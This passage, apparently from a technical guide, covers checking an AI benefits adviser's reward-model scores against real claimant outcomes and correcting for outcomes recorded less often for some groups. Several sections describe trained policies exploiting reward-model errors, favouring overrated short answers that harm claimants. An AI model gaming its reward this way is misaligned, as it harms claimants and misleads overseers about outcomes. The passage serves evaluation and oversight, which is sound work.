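where S is the score, Y the outcome, f the function fitted on the full sample and f₋ the one fitted without that response's part. If the outcomes come from a random sample of the new policy's own users, this removes the average error. If they come only from the old policy, it corrects for errors in fitting, and the 7.4% still depends on the old link holding under the new policy.

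The interval also has to account for the fact that a different sample would have produced a different calibration function. Landesberg and Narayan do this with a bootstrap, in which they redraw the prompts at random with replacement, refit the function, and recalculate the corrected estimate. They repeat this 2,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With 1,000 prompts and outcomes for 5% of them, about 90% of the variance came from the calibration function. Intervals that treated the function as exact contained the true value between 15% and 52% of the time, depending on the sample size.

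They also derive how to divide a budget between scores and outcomes:

outcomes per score = √(cost of a score / cost of an outcome) × √(calibration variance / scoring variance)

In their benchmark, a score cost about a sixteenth as much as an outcome, and the best share of cases to follow up was about 17%, well above the 5% they highlight. If following up a claimant cost 1,000 times as much as scoring a response and the variances were similar, the best share would be about 3%. Among 10,000 claimants, that would give about 300 outcomes, only about 30 of them losses. For rare harms, the operator should choose the number of outcomes to collect based on the precision required.

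### The mean residual test

The test in step 6 rests on a short derivation. Under a given policy, the true loss rate is E[Y] and the predicted rate is E[f(S)]. The error in the prediction is

E[Y] − E[f(S)] = E[Y − f(S)]

The right-hand side is the average residual, so the error in a policy's estimated value equals its average residual. The estimate is therefore right if the residuals average to zero, even if the function is wrong about every claimant. This is a much weaker requirement than Prentice's condition for a valid surrogate.

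The operator can estimate the true average residual from a random sample of people who used the new policy. The test divides the sample average by its standard error, which is the residuals' standard deviation over √n, and checks whether the result is too far from zero to be chance. In the running example, the scores predict that 7.4% of people will lose the benefit under the new policy, but the true rate is 9.6%, so the average residual is 9.6 − 7.4 = +2.2 percentage points.

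Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 outcomes per policy, which is too few here. Each outcome is either a loss or not, which gives the residuals a standard deviation of about 29 points. With 200 claimants, the standard error is 2.1 points, so a true error of 2.2 points would usually be indistinguishable from chance. The operator needs about 1,400 claimants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

A small sample that raises no alarm therefore doesn't show that the predictions are accurate. The guide to *CJE*, the software for the method, lists "inconclusive" as a separate result. To show that the predictions are accurate, an operator could require the whole 95% interval for the average residual to lie within 1 point of zero, which would take at least 3,300 claimants. Landesberg and Narayan tested four policies and, to adjust for the multiple tests, lowered the significance threshold for each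 from 5% to 1.25%. This makes false alarms less likely but real failures harder to detect, so it is a poor choice if the main danger is missing a harm.

With thousands of outcomes from the new policy, the operator could also just count the losses. The scores add little precision to that count, because in the table they explain only about 1.5% of the variation in who loses the benefit. Residuals are still worth calculating because they test the reward model by comparing the 9.6% of claimants who lost the benefit with the 7.4% predicted from the scores.

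### How the link breaks when the requests stay the same

A prediction rule often fails because its inputs change, for instance when a new kind of claimant starts using the service. The link between score and outcome can also fail when the requests stay the same, because the policy changes what a given score means.

Under the old policy, most responses with a score of 1.4 or more might be short answers to people with settled addresses and simple cases, of whom 5.5% lost the benefit. Because short answers score well, training has led the new policy to give them to almost everyone, including people whose letters go astray. The reward model still scores the text the same way, so these answers also get 1.4 or more. If the loss rates at lower scores stay the same, the rate among the high-scoring responses must have risen to about 8.6%, since 0.05 × 16% + 0.25 × 11% + 0.70 × 8.6% ≈ 9.6%.

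A policy that resembles the reward model may cause a similar problem. Landesberg and Narayan ran a second experiment on 257 programming problems, with GPT-4o-mini estimating the chance that each program would pass its tests. They fitted the calibration function on programs by the larger GPT-4o, 87.4% of which passed. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, only 80.9% passed and the average residual was −6.5 points, so the calibrated scores had predicted a pass rate about as high as GPT-4o's. The researchers attribute this to a model's preference for its own output. But weaker programs may look better than they are to any judge, and we can't distinguish the two explanations by testing only one such policy.

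A test can also fail because the function had the wrong shape. Persson and colleagues had a language model predict how often people would click on headlines from the news site Upworthy, calibrated the predictions, and compared them with real clicks in later experiments. The average residual was 3.8 standard errors from zero for a straight-line calibration, but 1.6 and 1.4 for two flexible ones. It is worth trying a more flexible function on the old data before concluding that the new policy broke the link.

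### What to do when the test fails

The first option is to refit the function using outcomes from the new policy, setting some aside to test the new fit. The second is to make no claim about levels, such as a loss rate of 7.4% or a fall of 2.6 points. The operator might still say which policy is better if the error is too small to change the order. In the example, the new policy is still better overall, with a loss rate of 9.6% against 10%, but the gain is much smaller than predicted. If the errors for the two policies differ by more than the predicted gap between their loss rates, the ranking is unreliable too.

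Landesberg and Narayan advise against adding the average residual to the estimate as a default, because this corrects only the average and leaves the function wrong at particular scores. It does give the right answer here (7.4 + 2.2 = 9.6).

These steps leave the reward model's errors in place. A calibration function that uses only the score, and never falls as the score rises, cannot put a low-scoring response above a high-scoring one. Training on calibrated scores would therefore still favour the short answer to the review letter. Refitting the function gives the operator a better forecast of the harm, but further training still rewards the responses that cause it. A failed test is a reason to find out which responses the reward model overrates and to collect new training data for them.

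### What the benchmark tested

The main benchmark used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies, one of them deliberately unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, supplied the scores. Because the "outcome" was GPT-5's score for the same response, the benchmark tests the statistical method but provides no evidence about whether the scores predict what happens to people. The software guide describes it as "a model-reference study, not human validation".

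| | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Policy pairs in the right order, average over all settings | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Policy pairs in the right order, all prompts, 5% of outcomes known | – | 99% |
| 95% intervals that contained the true value | 0% | about 95% |

The gain in ranking is modest because the task was fairly easy. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful policy, which any reasonable judge should put last. The improvement in the intervals matters more. The average raw score was typically wrong by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding prompts only narrowed the interval around the wrong value. The 95% figure excludes the unhelpful policy, for which the calibration was known to fail.

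With outcomes for 25% of responses, the exact copy of the original policy, the larger model and the version with a different system prompt all passed the mean residual test. The unhelpful policy failed, with an average residual of −0.31. Higher outcomes are better here, so the negative residual means that the calibrated scores greatly overestimated how well this policy did. The scores still correctly ranked it last.

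This fault was large and obvious. No policy in the benchmark had been trained to raise the judge's score, so the results do not show how well the test detects the subtler errors that such training produces.

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed a public sample of the data and found that 61% of GPT-4.1 nano's scores were exactly 0.85 and that its scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39. A calibration function based on the score alone must give every response scored 0.85 the same prediction, however much the responses differ. Sood suggests estimating how often one policy's answer beats another's on the same prompt, because the judge was better at ordering responses than at measuring them. In 49 such comparisons, the judge gave a tie 47% of the time and was right in 22 of the remaining 26. This approach suits ratings but not real outcomes, since no claimant experiences the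 results of both answers.

Some evidence comes from other kinds of outcome. In the programming experiment, where the outcome was whether code passed its tests, calibration with 5% of outcomes reduced the error by 18% for the two policies that passed the residual test, and calibration with 25% reduced it by 60%. The software guide also reports a check against physicians' grades of medical answers. Two language models were overconfident by 24.5 and 13 percentage points, and calibration on 5% of the grades brought the estimates to within about 2 points. None of these studies followed people for months. Physicians' grades are rater judgments, and a program passes or fails its tests at once.

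### Testing again after each round of training

A pass applies only to the policy the operator tested. Further training on the reward favors high-scoring responses, which include both better responses and ones the reward model overrates. As the share of overrated responses at a given score grows, a calibration function fitted on an earlier policy becomes too optimistic. Landesberg and Narayan recommend repeating the test on fresh outcomes, but they did not follow a policy through several rounds of training, so how quickly the link decays is still unknown.

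Training can also push scores beyond the range of the original sample. If the next policy often scores 2.3 but the sample has no scores above 1.7, isotonic regression will predict the same 5.5% loss rate at 2.3 as at 1.7. Landesberg and Narayan recommend making no claim about levels when more than 5% of responses fall outside the range and the function is flat at its edges.

Residuals grouped by score can reveal a problem earlier than the overall average. Suppose half of a policy's responses have high scores and an average residual of +2 points, and the other half have low scores and an average residual of −2. The overall average is zero, so the policy passes. If another round of training raises the share of high-scoring responses to 80%, and nothing else changes, the average residual becomes 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = +1.2 points. The grouped residuals would have shown before this round that the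 reward model overrated the high-scoring responses, which training favours.

Residuals grouped by score also help to locate a failure. Of the 2,000 outcomes under the adviser's new policy, about 1,400 belong to claimants whose responses scored 1.4 or more. Their average residual is +3.1 points, about four standard errors from zero, so the operator can start by reading the high-scoring responses. The lowest score has only 100 claimants and a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too wide to be informative. Grouping by score hides other errors, such as opposite errors for groups A and B at the same score.

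The operator should keep the residuals from every round, even those that arrive after a newer policy has been deployed. If the average residual rises from +0.5 to +1 to +2 points while the reward climbs, this suggests that the policies are increasingly exploiting the reward model's errors.

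## When some groups' outcomes are recorded less often

The mean residual test requires outcomes from a random sample of the people who used a policy, but routine records are rarely a random sample. A low recording rate can hide a harm or even make it look like an improvement.

### How outcomes escape the record

Some outcomes go unrecorded because nobody looked for them. A hospital usually learns that a patient has a blood infection only if someone orders a test. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at two American teaching hospitals, after matching the visits on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, doctors ordered a blood count in 63.0% of White patients' visits and 61.3% of Black patients', and a blood culture in 10.3% and 9.5%.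 They ordered troponin, a test for heart damage, more often for Black patients (19.3%) than for White patients (17.2%). These differences are small, but a difference of the same size matters more when a test is rare. If an infection were equally common in both groups and doctors ordered cultures at random within each group, recorded infections would be about 8% rarer in Black patients.

Other outcomes are recorded only if the person affected complains or appeals. People also move out of the area a record covers. American states, for example, each keep their own files on earnings and benefits. According to *Bounding the Effects of Social Experiments*, a participant who moves to another state has only zeros in the old state's files, so even a randomised experiment no longer gives a single estimate of the average effect. Foote and Stange (2022), in *Attrition from Administrative Data*, found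 that such moves were a particular problem for high earners and graduates of flagship universities. The effect of graduating from a flagship is 10% higher than an estimate based on in-state earnings alone. The direction of the error depends on what a blank means, because someone who has left the state looks jobless in an earnings file but appears to have kept their benefits in a file that lists only lost benefits.

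Software may fail to match two offices' records of the same person even when both are correct, for instance because a postcode has changed. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* tested the method that links national hospital records in England, using children's intensive care records that also had an independent identifier. The method missed 4.1% of true matches, which lowered the apparent readmission rate by 3.8%, and it made more errors for ethnic minority patients. *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage* reports that in mental health records from south-east London, every other ethnic group examined was less likely to match than the white group. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* warns that missed matches lead to undercounting when the match itself is the evidence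 of an outcome, as with a disease register.

Minorities do not always have lower linkage rates. The review *Data Linkage* found 14 studies that compared ethnic or racial groups. Seven reported lower linkage rates for minorities and five reported no difference. In one Australian study, records of mothers born in Australia were harder to link because more of these mothers used private hospitals whose records lacked mothers' full names.

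People may also drop out. A claimant who loses faith in the benefits adviser may close the account and ignore later messages. Several modest losses can combine to produce a low capture rate. If 70% of group B stay in the area, the operator can match 60% of those to the benefits office's file, and 70% of the matched people still let the operator see their status, the capture rate is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29%.

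### Selective labels

Researchers use the term "selective labels" when they know outcomes only for people who received a certain decision. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and illustrates it with a company that made small loans. Loan officers decided who got a loan, and the company recorded whether borrowers repaid. When an officer approved a loan that a model would have refused, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had defaulted. This check was impossible when an officer refused a loan that the model would have approved, because the applicant never had a loan to repay.

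De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe an analyst who wants P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y for people with traits X, but whose data give only P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that someone made the decision that reveals the outcome. The two differ if the decision-maker knew something relevant that X leaves out. Some people may also have no chance of entering the data. In Allegheny County, workers on a child maltreatment hotline decide which calls to investigate, and the researchers knew whether a child was later removed from home only for the investigated calls. If the workers never investigate a certain kind of call, a model can only extrapolate to it from other kinds.

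*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that never occur. A refused loan applicant neither repays nor defaults, but an untested patient is still either ill or not, and a claimant who lost a benefit has lost it even if nobody recorded the loss. The paper calls it naive to measure gaps between groups only among accepted people, and describes predicting the missing labels with a model instead.

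Such predictions can be worse than guessing. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They used data from emergency patients whose doctors had ordered cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, and trained the models to predict who would then need a stent or bypass surgery. They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Among catheterised patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.74 and 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUCs for predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days were between 0.38 and 0.48, so the patients they rated safer were more likely to have one.

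The researchers think this happens because doctors test a patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram only when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal recording may therefore go with a high rate of disease, and a model given only the recording learns to treat a normal one as a sign of disease. Part of the drop could come from the change of outcome, since the team had to use cardiac events for patients without test results. But models trained only on types of heart attack that show clearly on the recording still scored between 0.68 and 0.71 among untested patients, so that change can't explain the whole drop.

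Randomisation solves one version of the problem. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues showing that a lender can learn which of two decision procedures better separates good borrowers from bad ones by randomly assigning applicants to the procedures, even though it never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. Both groups contain the same share of people who would repay, so if one group has fewer good borrowers among its approved applicants, it must have more among its refusals. The result assumes that repayment depends on whether the applicant gets a loan and not on which procedure approved it. The adviser's operator cannot make the equivalent assumption, because the policies are supposed to affect whether claimants keep the benefit.

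### When unequal testing distorts a model

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied medical models whose developers label every untested patient as healthy. They define disparate censorship as a difference in testing rates between groups:

P(tested | group 0) ≠ P(tested | group 1)

Disparate censorship is not necessarily unfair, because one group may need more tests. Undertesting means that doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. It can occur even when overall testing rates are equal, if one group needs more tests than the other.

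Chang and colleagues asked when undertesting makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another, or unfairly rank one group's patients above the other's.

| How the groups differ | When undertesting creates a gap in ranking |
|---|---|
| Same mix of traits, and the same traits mean the same risk | Never |
| Different mix of traits, but the same traits mean the same risk | When doctors undertest the higher-risk group and miss cases |
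| Same mix of traits, but the same traits mean different risks | When doctors miss cases and do not choose whom to test by the traits that truly predict illness in each group |

If the groups do not differ at all, a model cannot treat them differently and performs equally well or badly for both. If only the mix of traits differs, the effect of missed cases can depend on which group they come from. Suppose illness is certain above some level of risk, and the model learns from patients of both groups at each level. As risk rises, a larger share of patients comes from the higher-risk group. If doctors miss cases in that group, recorded illness can fall as true risk rises, and the model learns to rank patients in the wrong order. If they miss cases in the lower-risk group instead, recorded illness still rises with true risk, and the model learns the correct order.

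Simulations supported this. The gap in ranking accuracy (AUC) between the groups grew as the team tested the higher-risk group less. When the team undertested the lower-risk group instead, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even when undertesting was so severe that the simulated doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. When different traits predicted illness in each group, the gap widened as the groups' patterns of illness diverged and as testing became less equal.

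The proofs rely on simplifying assumptions, including that traits predict illness perfectly and that doctors test everyone above a fixed threshold. The researchers say it is unclear how far these hold in practice. A more important limit for an outcome check is that the results concern ranking. If groups A and B were identical in every trait and in true harm, there would be no gap in ranking. But if 90% of harm were recorded in group A and 30% in group B, the record would still show three times as much harm in group A.

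### Reading a missing outcome as no harm

The benefits adviser's operator makes the same assumption as these medical developers when it counts a missing record as no loss. Even after every late record has arrived, it sees

recorded harm = true harm × capture rate among the people harmed

Suppose for now that harmed and unharmed people are equally likely to enter the records, and that the policy does not affect this.

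| | True harm, old to new | Recorded harm, old to new |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% to 8% | 9.0% to 7.2% |
| Group B | 10% to 16% | 3.0% to 4.8% |
| All claimants | 10% to 9.6% | 7.8% to 6.7% |

Under the new policy, group B looks safer than group A despite having twice the harm, as it did after the correction for late records. The rise within group B also shrinks from 6 percentage points to 1.8, so it is harder to detect. With the sample-size formula used for the full records, the operator needs

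7.85 × (0.030 × 0.970 + 0.048 × 0.952) / 0.018² ≈ 1,800

members of group B in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 490 if every outcome were recorded. The experiment has 2,000, which is just enough. The operator's failure threshold has to shrink too. A limit of 2 points on the true rise corresponds to 0.6 points in the records, and an operator who forgot this would find that the best estimate of the rise, 1.8 points, was within the limit.

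The overall result is more misleading. True harm falls by 0.4 points across all claimants, but recorded harm falls by 1.1 points, because the benefit to group A is three times as likely to be recorded as the harm to group B. The missing outcomes raise the experiment's chance of finding a significant overall improvement from 16% to about 84%, which makes the new policy more likely to pass.

Recorded harm within group B rises from 3.0% to 4.8%. This relative increase of 60% is still correct, because the same capture rate multiplies both figures and cancels out in the ratio. An operator who can't determine the capture rate should therefore compare the arms within each group as a ratio. This works only if the capture rate among harmed people is the same in both arms.

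### When the new policy changes who gets recorded

A policy can easily change the capture rate. Claimants who lose the benefit after bad advice may stop using the adviser, and the operator may then be unable to match them to the office's file. Suppose a new policy raises the harm rate in group B from 10% to 16%, but also halves the capture rate among harmed people, from 30% to 15%. Recorded harm then falls by a fifth, from 3.0% (10% × 0.30) to 2.4% (16% × 0.15), even though actual harm has risen by 60%.

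In general, the ratio of recorded harm rates equals the ratio of true harm rates times the ratio of capture rates, here 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. A 60% rise in harm looks like a reduction whenever capture falls below 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of its old level, which for group B means a capture rate below about 19%. More data would make the wrong answer look more certain. With about 11,500 members of group B in each arm, the operator would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant improvement that isn't real.

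An operator who knows whose status the office has recorded can also divide by the number of people with a recorded status instead of the total number of people. Whether this helps depends on whose status goes unrecorded.

| Group B | Old policy | New policy, everyone half as likely to be recorded | New policy, only harmed people half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Capture rate, harmed people | 30% | 15% | 15% |
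| Capture rate, unharmed people | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Capture rate, whole group | 30% | 15% | 27.6% |
| Recorded harm as a share of everyone | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Recorded harm as a share of recorded people | 10% | 16% | 8.7% |

If harmed and unharmed people drop out of the records at the same rate, dividing by the number of people recorded gives the right answer, and the fall in capture from 30% to 15% is an obvious warning. If only harmed people drop out, both calculations show an improvement. The fall in capture is also harder to detect, because the group's overall rate drops by only 2.4 points. The operator would need about 5,600 members of group B per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Every operator should compare capture rates between arms, which is easy to do, but similar rates do not show that the same kinds of people are missing from each arm.

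### How to estimate the capture rate

The simplest approach is to find a second source that learned about the same outcomes independently. Suppose a legal advice clinic has a list of 100 people from group B who wrongly lost the benefit, and the operator's records show the loss for 30 of them. The estimated capture rate is

harmed people found in both sources / harmed people found in the second source = 30/100 = 30%

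The operator should do this separately for each arm, and 100 names from each would usually be enough to tell 30% from 15%.

The estimate depends on the clinic's clients being as likely as other harmed people to appear in the records. They may be more likely, because people who seek help from one service are often in touch with others. Suppose half of the harmed people had a capture rate of 50% and the rest 10%, for a true average of 30%. If the clinic saw only people from the first half, the operator would estimate a capture rate of 50% and put group B's harm under the new policy at 4.8/0.5 = 9.6% instead of 16%. Missed matches cause the opposite error. If the software missed a third of the 30 true matches, the capture rate would seem to be 20% and the harm 24%.

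A second source can also show whose information is missing. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health* linked American health records to Census Bureau data and matched 5.86 million people, 93.9% of the total. The health records alone showed how often race was missing, and the link showed that it was missing much more often for Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The two sources also differed on race for 8.0% of people, so a second source is not necessarily correct.

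**Repeated reports of one event** make it possible to estimate capture without a second source. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, wanted to know how quickly New Yorkers report problems with street trees. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few fallen branches or few people who report them. The researchers separated the two by using the first report as proof that a problem existed, then counting further reports until the city inspected it or a fixed period ended:

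reporting rate = number of repeat reports / total time observed after first reports

Suppose 100 fallen branches are each observed for 10 days after the first report, and people file 200 more reports in total. The rate is 200/1,000 = 0.2 reports per branch per day, so a fallen branch goes unreported for an average of five days.

Liu and colleagues used 223,416 requests to New York City's parks department to estimate reporting delays. They estimated an average delay of 2.2 days for a hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days for a similar one in Queens. For a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements, the estimates were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Across smaller areas, reporting rates differed by as much as a factor of three. The number of reported problems per tree had a slight negative relationship with the estimated reporting rate, so it was a poor measure of these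 differences.

When problems can disappear before anyone reports them, slower reporting means fewer are ever recorded. Under the same simple model, the chance of at least one report within T days is 1 − exp(−rate × T). If hazards lasted five days, residents would report about 90% of them in Manhattan and 69% in Queens.

The method assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate, and that the city keeps duplicate reports. Liu and colleagues say it suits public problems such as potholes but not private ones such as bed bugs in a flat. A lost benefit is a private problem, since usually only the claimant or a helper would report it. The operator might still use the method for faults that affect many claimants separately, such as a benefits office repeatedly losing forms.

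**Comparing people with the same traits** can show how much more common a harm is in one group than in another, even if its true rate in either group remains unknown. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, call their version PURPLE. It makes three assumptions:

- Every recorded case is real.
- Within a group, every true case is equally likely to enter the record.
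- People with the same traits have the same risk, whichever group they belong to.

The chance of a recorded case is then a product:

P(recorded case | traits, group) = P(true case | traits) × capture rate of the group

An analyst can't tell whether cases are common and capture is low, or cases are rare and capture is high, because doubling the case rate and halving the capture rate gives the same rate of recorded cases. But this unknown multiplier is the same for both groups, so it cancels when the analyst compares them. In the adviser example, suppose harm under the new policy depends only on how often people move.

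| New policy | Settled address | Moves often |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 75% | 25% |
| Share of group B | 25% | 75% |
| True harm (unknown to the operator) | 4% | 20% |
| Recorded harm, group A | 3.6% | 18% |
| Recorded harm, group B | 1.2% | 6% |

Among people with the same housing situation, recorded harm is three times as high in group A, so the method infers that group A's capture rate is three times group B's. It then applies one set of rates to both groups. With group A's recorded rates, the averages are

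- Group A: 0.75 × 3.6% + 0.25 × 18% = 7.2%
- Group B: 0.25 × 3.6% + 0.75 × 18% = 14.4%

The ratio is 2, which is correct, although the operator still doesn't know that the true rates are 8% and 16%.

Shanmugam and Pierson applied the method to women admitted to hospital from an emergency department, where doctors often miss intimate partner violence. They estimated that such violence was about twice as common among patients recorded as legally unmarried as among other patients. The estimate agrees with earlier research, but nobody knows the true ratio in these data. It also covers only women who reached the hospital, and the method can't account for people who appear in no record.

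Data can cast doubt on the assumptions. If group A's recorded rate were three times group B's among settled people but six times among those who move often, a single capture rate per group would not fit. A good fit proves little, however, because the true cases are not observed. If the group with more harm also has a higher risk among people with the same traits, PURPLE underestimates the ratio of harm between the groups, so its estimate is still useful as a minimum.

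PURPLE can't compare the adviser's policies, because it assumes that people with the same traits face the same risk, and randomisation gives both arms the same mix of traits. If the operator treated the arms as PURPLE's two groups, the method would estimate a harm ratio close to 1 regardless of the new policy's effect, and attribute any difference in recorded harm to capture.

### When the group label arrives late

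Group labels can be late or missing too. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.3 million adult patients of American primary care practices. The practices eventually recorded every patient's race or ethnicity, but they did so late for 73%, and for over half the delay was at least 60 days.

Because the data showed when each entry arrived, the team could reconstruct what an analyst would have seen at the time. They took about 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018 and calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group. Just after the quarter ended, only 59% of the patients had a recorded race. The team then repeated the calculation with everyone's race filled in and the health data unchanged. The differences, in percentage points, were:

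| | Average error in a group's rate | Average error in the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Hypertension | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Depression | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Depression screening | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.86 | 2.06 |
| HbA1c test (for diabetes) | 4.78 | 1.34 |

The average error in a group's rate was 2.15 points, and the largest was 5.56 points, for HbA1c tests among Hispanic patients. Most early figures were too low because patients whose race was recorded late were older and sicker and made more visits. Errors in the same direction partly cancel when an analyst compares two groups, so the gaps between groups were more accurate than the rates. White patients were overrepresented among the late entries and Hispanic patients were underrepresented, so an analyst can't assume that delays mostly affect minorities.

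Local estimates could be much less accurate. In individual practices, 13.4% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the more complete data showed a gap of over 5 points.

Gosciak and colleagues also tried a common remedy, which uses a patient's name and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. It reduced the average error in the groups' rates for all six measures, but significantly reduced the error in the gaps between groups for only three. It often overestimated rates for minority groups. The study left out about 900,000 patients with no usable record of race, so it does not show how well the remedy would work for them.

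For the adviser, late labels could hide the harm to group B even if the office shared every outcome. Suppose the operator learns who belongs to group B from a questionnaire that claimants fill in after a few months. If 70% of unharmed members answer it but only 40% of harmed members do, the harm rate among known members under the new policy is

(0.16 × 0.4) / (0.16 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.7) ≈ 9.8%

This is close to the true 10% under the old policy, so the 60% rise would almost disappear. Asking the question at sign-up, before assigning anyone to a policy, prevents this because neither the advice nor its result can affect who answers.

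## Correcting for missing outcomes

An operator who knows how often each group's outcomes are recorded can try to correct for the missing ones. The simplest methods assume that people with unrecorded outcomes resemble recorded people with the same traits. Other methods assume less and give a range instead of a single figure. The operator can also find some of the people whose outcomes are missing, which costs more but replaces much of the guesswork with data.

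### Weighting the people in the records

Under the new policy, the benefits adviser's operator knows the six-month status of 7,200 people from group A and 600 from group B. Of these, 576 people in group A and 96 in group B wrongly lost the benefit. The plain average is 672/7,800, or 8.6%, compared with 10% under the old policy. The new policy therefore appears to reduce harm by 1.4 percentage points, when the true reduction is 0.4 points.

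Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to people from groups that the records cover poorly:

estimated harm rate = (1/n) × sum of Y / π(X) over everyone in the records

Here n is the number of people in the arm, Y is 1 for a wrongful loss and 0 otherwise, and π(X) is the capture rate among people with traits X. Each recorded member of group A counts as 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 people, and each recorded member of group B counts as 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3.

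- Group A: 576/0.9 = 640 harms
- Group B: 96/0.3 = 320 harms

The total is 960 in 10,000, which matches the true rate of 9.6%. But weighting by group only restores the right mix of groups. It still assumes that group B's rate is 16%, the rate among its 600 members in the records, so the estimate is wrong if those 600 differ from the rest of the group.

Weighting therefore depends on the missing-at-random assumption that, among people with the same recorded traits, whether an outcome was recorded is unrelated to what it was. This assumption can fail when the operator leaves out a trait. Suppose the records include outcomes for 60% of group B's settled members but only 20% of its frequent movers, which still averages 30% across the group. As before, 4% of settled people and 20% of frequent movers lose the benefit under the new policy.

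| Group B, new policy | People | In the records | Recorded harms | Estimate, weighting by group | Estimate, weighting by group and housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled address | 500 | 300 | 12 | 40 | 20 |
| Moves often | 1,500 | 300 | 60 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 600 | 72 | 240 (12%) | 320 (16%) |

Weighting on more traits does not help when harm itself makes a person's outcome less likely to be recorded. In the earlier case where the new policy halved the capture rate among harmed members of group B, the operator sees 48 harms among the 552 people with recorded outcomes, so weighting estimates a harm rate of 8.7% when the true rate is 16%.

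Schubert and colleagues tried weighting in a simulation of their heart-test problem, where doctors chose whom to test partly from a clinical sign missing from the model's input. The model's AUC among untested patients was 0.378, and weighting by the input alone did not change it. Weighting by both the input and the clinical sign raised it to 0.638. Weights based only on the input are the same for all patients with the same input, so they cannot correct the share of those patients who are ill.

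Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, point out that outcomes are missing at random if a lottery decides whose outcomes become known and its odds depend only on recorded traits. The missing-at-random assumption may fail when whoever decides also uses "soft information", such as interviews or documents that never reach the data. For example, a caseworker who closes a file after a phone call may be relying on something said in the call that was never recorded.

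Weighting also requires positivity, meaning that every kind of person has some chance of entering the records. Suppose 200 members of group B have no fixed address, the software can never match them to the office's file, and 80 of them lose the benefit. The operator has no records from these people to weight, so it can estimate the loss rate only for the other 1,800, which is 240/1,800, or 13.3%. Very low capture rates also cause trouble, because at 1% each recorded person stands for 100, and a single recorded loss adds 100 to the estimated number of losses. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) explains that data can reveal some failures of positivity but cannot test whether outcomes are missing at random.

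### Combining weights with predictions

The operator could instead predict each missing outcome from the person's traits. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, call this extrapolation, and found that it could produce scoring models with smaller gaps between groups than weighting did. It also relies on outcomes being missing at random, and its errors matter most in the groups with the fewest records. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* gives a formula for this, which for the adviser becomes

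estimated gap = true gap + (u_B × e_B − u_A × e_A)

where u is the share of a group with no recorded outcome and e is the average prediction error among those people. Suppose the operator fits a model mostly to group A, and it predicts 8% harm for everyone who is missing. That is right for group A but 8 points too low for group B. The estimated gap between the groups is then 8 + 0.7 × (−8) = 2.4 points instead of 8. The same error in group A would have changed that group's rate by only 0.8 points.

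Doubly robust estimation combines a prediction with weights:

estimated harm rate = average of [m(X) + (R/π(X)) × (Y − m(X))]

Here m(X) is the predicted harm rate for people with traits X, and R is 1 for people in the records and 0 for everyone else. The formula corrects predictions with residuals, like the earlier one for reward scores, but weights each residual by 1/π(X). The answer is right if either the predictions or the capture rates are right. In the housing example, the estimates for group B are:

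| | Capture rates right (60% and 20%) | Capture rates wrong (30% for both) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions right (4% and 20%) | 16% | 16% |
| Predictions wrong (10% for both) | 16% | 12% |

Suppose the model's predictions are wrong but the capture rates are right. The operator starts from the 200 harms the model predicted in total. Among settled people with recorded outcomes, the model predicted 30 harms and 12 occurred. Among frequent movers with recorded outcomes, it also predicted 30, but 60 occurred. The operator divides each difference by the group's capture rate, 0.6 for settled people and 0.2 for frequent movers, and adds the results to the starting total. The estimate is 200 − 18/0.6 + 30/0.2 = 320 harms, or 16%.

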